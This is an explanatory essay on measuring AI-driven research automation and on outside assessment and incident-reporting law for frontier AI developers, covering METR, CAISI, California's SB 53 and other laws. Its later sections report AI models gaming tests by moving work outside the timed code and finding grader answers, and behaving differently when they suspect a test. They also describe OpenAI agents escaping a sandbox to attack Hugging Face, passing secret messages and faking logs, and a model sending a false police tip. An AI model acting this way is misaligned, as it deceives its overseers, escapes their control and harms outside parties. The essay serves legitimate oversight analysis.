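Staff surveys are cheap and companies are fairly willing to share them, but people can be badly wrong about their own productivity. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source programmers worked on their own projects, with AI allowed on only some tasks. METR (2026) found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers thought AI had made them faster, and their estimates of its effect were too favorable by about 40 percentage points on average.

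The AI tools of early 2025 are long out of date. METR began a new trial that August with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers returning from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and newcomers took 4% less, though neither result ruled out a slowdown.

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If AI saves 10% of the time on nine equally long tasks and 90% on a tenth, the average saving is 18%, but the trial finds only 10% if the programmer withholds the tenth task. The lower pay in the second trial, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made the problem worse. An AI company would face the same difficulty if it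 asked its own researchers to give up AI for half their tasks.

### Speed and value

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded.

AI can change which tasks people choose, so staff may sincerely report both a large speed-up and little gain in the value of their work. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work that AI does not speed up, and 4 hours using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's tasks would have taken 156 hours, so the speed-up is 3.9 times. If the website hardly matters to the research, the gain in value is close to zero.

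Even the estimates of value may be too high. Respondents thought AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Participants in the first trial believed they had a similar gain while AI was slowing them down. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

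Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be representative either. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. If more people learn about such biases, reported gains could fall between surveys even if productivity stays the same.

### Anthropic's fourfold gain

In an earlier survey, Anthropic employees reported a 50% productivity gain from Claude. When the company polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated producing around four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic thinks the true gain is somewhat smaller.

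It is hard to know what the respondents meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by an AI safety research group, distinguishes several meanings of a fourfold gain:

- The company would do equally well without AI if its staff did everything four times as fast.
- It would do equally well without AI if it had four times as many similar employees.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
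- AI does three-quarters of the work.

Redwood prefers the first meaning because it relates most directly to the pace of research. It estimates that if staff work *X* times as fast and the computing power available for experiments stays the same, AI progress speeds up by a factor of

⅔ × *X*^0.55 + ⅓

The last third represents progress from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. If *X* is 4, progress is about 1.75 times as fast. The author's guess for *X* was 1.55, which would make progress about 1.2 times as fast.

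The exponent is also uncertain. The author finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which give results from 1.3 to 2.1 when *X* is 4. Anthropic's danger threshold was a doubling of progress, so even a perfect survey might not have shown whether the company had crossed it.

Anthropic argued in its technical documentation for Mythos Preview that progress had not doubled, because promising ideas still need computing power for large-scale tests. It estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. By Redwood's formula, a gain of 5.3 would be enough. Anthropic and Redwood may define productivity differently, which is a reason to publish the survey question along with the answer.

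Anthropic also found that staff's early impressions of the model were too favorable. In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited it with several major research contributions. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and that in some cases the model had carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that staff had underrated.

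A separate survey asked 18 people whether the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and one said yes. With so few respondents, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from near zero to 27%. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that an earlier Anthropic survey about a different model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

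Redwood would prefer an outside organization to run the same survey at every company. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the value of employees' work, and Delaney and colleagues suggest recording how long people spend on each question. These changes would make answers easier to compare but would not remove a bias shared by staff at every company.

### What developers do not know about their own models

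Developers can also be wrong about their models' capabilities. Anthropic once used automated research tasks to show that its models fell short of dangerous levels. In one task, a model speeds up the code that trains a small language model, and a fourfold speed-up corresponds to four to eight hours of skilled human work. Mythos Preview averaged a speed-up of nearly 52-fold. It and other recent models passed almost every threshold on the tasks, so Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use them to show that a model was below the level of concern.

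Raw scores can also be too high. In the training task, Mythos Preview moved the work outside the part of the program that the test timed. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's answers and trained on them. Anthropic's checks caught both, but a company with weaker checks could report an inflated score without knowing it.

A shortage of hard tests also makes trends uncertain. Anthropic's internal capability index contained few benchmarks difficult enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. The company estimated that capabilities were improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which earlier model it took as the start of the change.

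Models may also behave better when they suspect a test, as Claude 3.7 did. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

As a worst case, suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. It would misbehave about ten times in 1,000 runs of real work. But if it suspected a test in 96% of 1,000 test runs, only 40 runs could reveal the misbehavior, and there would be a 67% chance of seeing none. A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently, so the real distortion may be much smaller, but the developer may not know how large it is.

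If every company sincerely makes the same mistake, neither penalizing lies nor averaging the companies' reports can correct it. Incidents in real work are a useful check because they do not depend on an artificial test, although models may evade the monitors meant to detect these incidents.

### Early and late measures

Chan and colleagues warn that many of the fourteen measures record automation that has already happened. Spending, headcount and defects in finished work lag the most. Test scores come earlier, because a model can usually do a task before a company reorganizes its research around it, but nobody can reliably predict from a score when automation will follow. Permission lists may also give some notice, since a company has to let AI launch training runs before AI can do so routinely.

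Figures on past computing use would reveal a large training run only after it had started. Such runs need months of planning and reserved hardware, so figures on reservations would give advance notice. Publishing them would give rivals the same notice, so they are suitable only for confidential reports.

Companies could begin with capital shares, calculated under common accounting rules, and a shared set of tests run in the same way. Defects, major decisions, subversion incidents, productivity gains and categories of computing power need common definitions before anyone combines them. For example, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 6% of Anthropic's R&D computing power, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven R&D, went to safety work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described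 the same figures as 6 to 12% of computing resources going to safety monitoring.

The research group Epoch AI has already developed a common scale for automation, running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Anthropic applied the scale to internal records in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, and found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading (AL4) means that AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated (AL3) in more than 90% of the work. That figure has little room left to rise, so the share that AI leads is now more informative.

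Anthropic wants other developers to publish comparable figures, but acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to grade AI's work carries risks. Companies would have to agree on what counts as one piece of work, how much weight it gets and who grades it. They could test their agreement by all grading the same fictional work records. If one company put 20% of the records at AL4 and another put 40% there, the difference would come from the grading, so it would be too early to average the companies' real figures.

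## Outside assessors who see several developers

An outsider who examines several developers can apply one definition and one grading method to all of them, so the companies don't have to agree on either. The outsider can also compare the companies' answers, as bank supervisors did in 2009, and publish a finding about the group without releasing each company's data. METR and government testers in the US and Britain have begun to do this for AI.

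### METR's industry-wide assessment

In its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November, METR said it wanted to judge regularly whether the frontier AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. It would assess each company rather than each model, then combine these assessments into a public one. It would use evidence from AI's real-world effects, tests of the most advanced models, extrapolation, and information it requested from the companies.

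METR's earlier reviews were narrower. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released that November, METR asked whether the model was a low-risk step up from earlier ones and looked six months ahead. It left out the risk that a model might sabotage the company's own work, partly because assessing that risk convincingly might require much closer collaboration with the developer.

In 2026 METR piloted the plan with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities, internal use and monitoring, and their answers included facts missing from their public documents. This account comes from *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the paper on disclosures about internal deployment. The companies let METR publish its report without their approval. This pilot is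 the clearest case so far of an outsider turning several AI developers' private information into one public report.

Only Anthropic let a METR employee work inside the company during the pilot, so METR had less opportunity to check the other three companies' answers against their internal systems.

An industry-wide risk is not an average of company risks. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of a serious loss of control in the next year at 1, 2, 3 and 10% for four fictional developers. If the risks are independent, the chance that it happens to at least one of them is

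1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.90) = 15.3%

The average is only 4%. The combined figure is also higher than the risk at the worst company, so people who knew only that company's risk would still underestimate the total.

### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. They can check the documents against how the software behaves and what the staff remember. On its first such visit, to Anthropic in March 2026, METR found previously unknown weaknesses in how the company monitored its AI agents.

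The second began after OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because they needed to clarify how OpenAI had put together the data and to fill gaps in it. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The terms of publication have varied at least as much as the access.

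| Assessment | What the outsiders got | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, 2026 | Questionnaire answers and other non-public information | No right to approve the report, but some context came out without a mark at each gap |
| OpenAI incident, July–August 2026 | Six days on site, transcripts and answers from staff | Anything non-public except an agreed description of the scope and terms |
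| Anthropic's research speed, autumn 2026 | Eleven weeks with internal data and staff | Non-public information, which included most of the evidence METR found most informative |

So outsiders learned the least about the supporting evidence in the longest of the three assessments. An assessor with more access can base its conclusions on more evidence, but the company also has more to redact.

Dario Amodei has since committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with ongoing access, desks and company laptops. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments because companies change their models, tools and permissions so often that a one-off review soon goes out of date. One-off reviews also let a company invite assessors when it expects a good result, and even a fixed schedule gives it time to prepare.

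### Four levels of publication

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of publication. In each case the developer receives the full findings, and the public gets one of the following:

- nothing, not even the news that an assessment took place
- a statement that names the developer and gives the purpose and dates
- a summary of the scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations
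- a detailed report that adds the methods, evidence, reasoning and unresolved questions

A bare statement that an assessment took place can mislead, because readers may assume the company passed. A summary can include a standard rating, which would make it easier to compare developers and combine their results. But readers need a detailed report to judge whether the rating follows from the evidence.

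The paper recommends detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would get a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions. It could remove information sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. Amodei has proposed similar limits. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. The developer would then publish a response explaining which recommendations it would adopt, and by when.

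Quarterly reports would be fast for auditing but slow for AI. If each report came out on the day its evidence was collected, the latest one would be a month and a half old on average. A month of negotiating redactions would raise this to two and a half months, about the time between the end of Model 3's training and the release of Mythos 5.2. A quarterly report would therefore give little advance warning of a model the company released promptly. It would be far more useful for models the company never released, and for internal use.

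### How a right to withdraw biases the result

A developer might agree to an assessment only if it can later block publication of the findings. Under the exit clause that Charnock and colleagues describe, the public would still learn the assessment's purpose and dates, but nothing else.

Suppose assessors grade many developers for safety, the grades are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and developers block the publication of every grade below 40. The published grades average 70, while the true average is 50. A reader who knows that 100 assessments produced 60 reports can correct for this. The 40 missing grades lie between 0 and 40 and average about 20, so the overall average is about 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50. This correction requires knowing how many assessments took place, so it is useful to disclose that an assessment happened even if nothing else about it is published.

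The correction works less well in practice. A developer may withdraw to protect a trade secret rather than to hide a bad grade, and laboratory subjects were not suspicious enough of silence even in a much simpler setting. An exit clause can also affect published grades. If an assessor plans to give a 37 but knows the developer will block anything below 40, the assessor has a reason to raise the grade to 40.

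With only four developers, one withdrawal can change the conclusion. If the developer with a 10% risk withdraws, the combined risk of the remaining three is 5.9%, compared with 15.3% for all four. A finding that no frontier developer poses a significant risk is even more vulnerable to a withdrawal, because it requires evidence about all of them. The assessor can then make that finding only about the other three, and the company that withdrew is the one most likely to pose a significant risk.

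The assessor could keep the withdrawn company in the combined figure and leave out only its separate report. But if the other three risks are public, readers can work out the fourth from the total:

1 − (1 − 0.153) / (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97) = 10%

If the assessor published only that the combined risk was between 10 and 20%, readers could narrow the fourth company's risk to between about 4 and 15%. Publishing the range protects the company a little and still gives a government most of the warning it needs.

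The case for an exit clause is that it brings in companies that would otherwise refuse. Without one, perhaps only the developers with risks of 1% and 2% would agree to an assessment. With one, all four might agree and three might publish. The public would get one more report, and the assessor would know about the developer with a 10% risk. This knowledge helps only if the assessor can report it to someone. Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board, and eventually to a government body. They acknowledge that possible reports to the government may put companies off while assessments are voluntary. They don't recommend an exit clause, and they want guarantees that developers cannot block findings.

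### How redaction biases the result

Redaction can bias a report even if the company follows the rules. Suppose six indicators put the speed-up of a company's research at 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.0 times, an average of 2.0. The three highest come from the company's newest methods, so it has a legitimate commercial reason to remove them. The remaining three average 1.4. The company hasn't suppressed anything for being unfavorable, but readers who rely on what's left will greatly underestimate the speed-up.

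This problem is hard to avoid with capabilities, because the strongest evidence of progress is often the most useful to a rival. The best remedy is for the assessor to publish its own conclusion based on all the evidence, 2.0 in this example, and to state that the redactions are material. Readers then have the right number and know they cannot check it.

Whether cuts are marked also matters. Readers who see a black bar know that something is missing and can ask about it, but when cuts are unmarked, as in METR's pilot, they can't tell whether an argument was thin to begin with or has been shortened.

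### One assessor or several

An assessor who works with competing companies could carry secrets from one to another, even unintentionally. While inside a company, assessors may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their task. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, checks on any notes that leave the building, and a waiting period before an assessor may join a competitor. They argue that, with strict enough rules, an assessor could in some respects pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to go straight to a rival.

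Information can also get out through the courts. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An assessor with files on four AI developers would be an attractive target for similar demands. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators warn the developer of any such demand, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep the material confidential.

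Using the same assessor for every company makes their figures easier to compare, but the figures then share that assessor's errors, which averaging cannot remove. Different assessors would be less likely to make the same mistake, but their figures would be harder to combine. One solution is for all assessors to use the same questionnaire and for a second organization to repeat part of each assessment.

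There may not be enough assessors for this. METR's latest review of Anthropic took eleven weeks. At that rate, quarterly reports on one developer would take one team 44 weeks a year, so covering four developers would require four teams, and more if any reviews were repeated.

### Government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which followed earlier ones with other developers. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements, including some of unreleased leading models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so CAISI can see abilities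 that are hidden from customers.

NIST did not announce how many of these evaluations it had published. Longterm Wiki's *NIST*, an index of the agency's publications, lists two reports on American models tested before release, one on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on OpenAI's o1. If the index is complete, NIST has published fewer than one in twenty of these evaluations.

CAISI has also published evaluations of Chinese models, such as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* and *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. These probably do not count toward the 40, because CAISI needs no agreement to test a model that anyone can download.

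The evaluations of Chinese models show how an outsider can counter selective reporting. DeepSeek's technical report suggested that its V4 model was competitive with leading American ones. CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks before it knew the results, and NIST reported that the model did worse on some tests that DeepSeek had not included.

In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order set up a classified process for measuring models' cyberattack skills and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked that CAISI be free to publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd,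 *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department why it had blocked the reports and removed documents about the testing agreements from its website.

By November CAISI had a new name, CAISSI, but no permanent leader. According to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the government might alter or bury findings to please the industry, while others thought the closer tie might bring the center more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

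At least one report came out after the pause began. On July 23, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps. The most capable American models averaged 28.5, but the report does not name them in that comparison.

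This is a small working example of aggregation. Readers who don't know how many models are in such an average also have trouble working out the individual results. A developer whose model reached 27 steps could infer that its rival reached 30 if there were two models, but only that its rivals averaged 29.25 if there were three. In this case the secrecy protected little, because the American models had public versions that rivals could test. The same format would be more valuable for unreleased models.

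The two institutes also place models on a common scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of the tasks, a model 400 points above it should solve about 91%. CAISI could include unreleased models in the American trend on this scale and publish only the trend line. Outsiders would then see an acceleration before the models behind it were released, although a sudden jump might reveal the company responsible if it was widely known to be about to finish a large training run.

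A government tester does not depend on AI companies for its income, but it has interests of its own. The administration's AI plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and results that favor American models suit a government that wants to lead in AI. The published comparisons may well be accurate, but readers who see many reports on flaws in Chinese models and few on flaws in American models cannot infer that American models have fewer flaws.

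### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* gives both sides' accounts of the dispute.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't explain what he had done wrong. He also said that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied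 it, and the researchers wrote in their joint letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Wang wrote that remaining employees would conclude that working closely with outside safety groups could get them fired.

OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company also cited a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but gave no details. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns, and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

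Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because the evidence is private. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful work with an assessor. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. If staff do not know which facts they may share, the safest course is to share only what the assessor specifically asks for, and an assessor cannot ask about a problem it has no reason to suspect.

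The legal protections that Charnock and colleagues propose mainly cover evaluators, who would be safe from lawsuits if they stayed within the agreed scope. The OpenAI dispute suggests that employees need similar protection. An agreement could list what they may discuss, name someone who can quickly settle doubtful cases, and rule out punishment for honest answers within those limits. A company would benefit too, because it could point to a written rule if an employee leaked its secrets.

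### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could extend outside assessment to more companies. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* describes the accord as a change of course for the administration. It had distrusted the most likely evaluators, partly because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation. The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

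Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by January 31, 2027. The White House announced these dates on December 3, 2026, after a meeting with the companies. An Illinois law will separately require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits.

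The announced milestones cover hiring auditors and setting up internal controls, but not publication. If each auditor reports only to the company that hired it, the public will learn little more than that an audit took place, which is the second of the four levels. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors also recreate the arrangement that produced many false readings in Gujarat.

The six companies could still make their audits usable for a public signal at little extra cost if they agreed on a few terms before signing the contracts. Every auditor would ask a common set of questions about its company as of the same date and send the answers to one organization, which would publish the combined results and name any company whose answers were missing. The companies could agree on these terms more easily before the auditors have found anything, because no company yet knows whether it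 will want to withdraw.

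## Reports that the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires AI developers to send the state some of their private information and requires the state to combine part of it into a yearly summary. The law covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

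### What developers must tell California

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
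- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

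The first three kinds of incident require actual harm, so a near miss counts only if the model deceived its developer. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), lawmakers narrowed some of the bill's categories to incidents that result in harm.

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law does not require the developer to say when or how it discovered the incident.

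Large developers must also send OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Lawmakers had originally wanted developers to publish these assessments.

Developers file both kinds of report confidentially through an online portal, which Cal OES describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot use a records request to get them. Cal OES may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

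### The yearly summary

Starting on January 1, 2027, OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that other laws forbid OES to reveal.

The first report has not appeared. It is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's register of required reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

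The law leaves OES a lot of discretion over the report's contents. A single number would arguably satisfy it, but a table of incidents by kind and severity would be far more useful. The report only has to cover incidents, and nothing requires OES to publish even an aggregate of the internal-use summaries, which are the part of SB 53 most relevant to unreleased models.

A yearly report is also slow. If incidents come in evenly over the year, the average wait for the next report is six months. With two months for the developer to notice the incident and the 15 days it has to file, the total delay is about eight and a half months. That is acceptable for learning which safeguards keep failing, but too late to warn anyone about a new capability.

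The Attorney General must produce a similar report, on the same schedule, about disclosures by employees. The report must protect the employees' confidentiality and will count only disclosures from "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized late amendments that narrowed eligibility, and the Assembly committee's list of changes includes the removal of contractors. An engineer on a product team can still report a violation under an older law, but the Attorney General's figures would not include that disclosure.

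SB 53 protects covered employees who go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside assessors such as METR, so it would not clearly have protected the OpenAI researchers who talked to them.

California and New York could also be left with little to summarize if developers reported only to the federal government. OES may accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is about as strict, even if it doesn't require reports to California. New York's regulator will have a similar power, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

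### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes it as closer to California's law than the original was. Both laws define a critical safety incident with the same four parts, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The main difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred, a deadline that the law firm Fisher Phillips calls one of the most contentious points in the negotiations.

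The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a code of practice from July 2025 explains how. Under the code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
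| What developers report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches without injuries |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that it occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
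| What the public gets | Anonymized yearly summary, due from 2027 | Yearly report on AI safety risks, from 2028 | No duty to publish incident reports |

New York's shorter deadline will matter less than it seems, because neither state receives reports of events outside their shared definition. The EU's broader definition probably makes more difference to what a government learns, but not to what the public learns.

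Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) counts both it and RAISE among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired. SB 315's main addition is independent audits to check what developers say. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require such audits of large frontier developers every year, starting in 2028.

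### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was the first big test of SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing. OpenAI had switched off its models' safety filters to measure how well the models could hack. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, then searched for the answers to the test.

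Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board the agents had set up, and about 700 joined the attack. They left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But at a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of OES told state lawmakers that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

The first three kinds of incident clearly do not fit, since nobody was hurt and no one has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion. The fourth comes closer to fitting. KQED says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI ran. On a strict reading, though, the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Agents that falsify their own logs are arguably deceiving their developer. The incident would still count only if they did so in a way that showed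 a materially higher catastrophic risk, which a developer has to judge for itself before deciding whether to report.

An OES spokesperson defended the outcome, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Some limit is reasonable, because an emergency agency that receives reports of every minor breach may miss the serious ones. But in this incident AI agents escaped a leading developer's control and attacked another company, which seems like exactly the kind of event an early-warning system should cover.

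OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance. The public learned the details because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to publish them and OpenAI gave outside investigators access. OpenAI restricted the investigators to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well it had responded.

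Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed unauthorized access by their own models, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local notes that SB 53 did not cover those cases either.

### The false police tip

In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026).

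Nobody was injured, so SB 53 would not have required a report. Even if it had, Anthropic might well have met the 15-day deadline, which runs from discovery. Only a week or two seems to have passed between discovery and the call to the police. Nearly all of the delay came earlier, while nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip. New York's 72-hour deadline also starts only once the developer has determined that an incident occurred, so it never starts for a developer that doesn't look at its logs.

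A law could limit this delay by requiring developers to review their logs within a fixed time. OpenAI proposed something similar in August, when it asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

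Federal agencies have a broader definition. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on "control incidents". Hoefer explains that in these incidents, an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take and thereby compromises the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near misses. The events of 2026 would probably fall under the definitions as follows.

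| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | Would OpenAI's amendment require monitoring for it? | Federal control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to OES | Yes | Yes |
| Claude models enter three organizations' systems | No | Probably | Unclear |
| A Claude model files 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website | No | Probably not | Probably |
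| A Claude model sends a false tip to the police | No | Probably not | Probably |

OpenAI's amendment would probably miss the last two because the models used ordinary web forms and did not need to break through any security. It is unclear whether the federal definition covers the second event, because the models were following instructions to hack. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), that someone had connected the test environments to the internet by mistake and that the models acted as if they were still in the exercise. The failure was therefore arguably Anthropic's. A definition based on what a model did without instructions can miss accidents caused by a badly built test.

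### What a $1 million fine can deter

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that fail to report an incident, make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or don't follow their own safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

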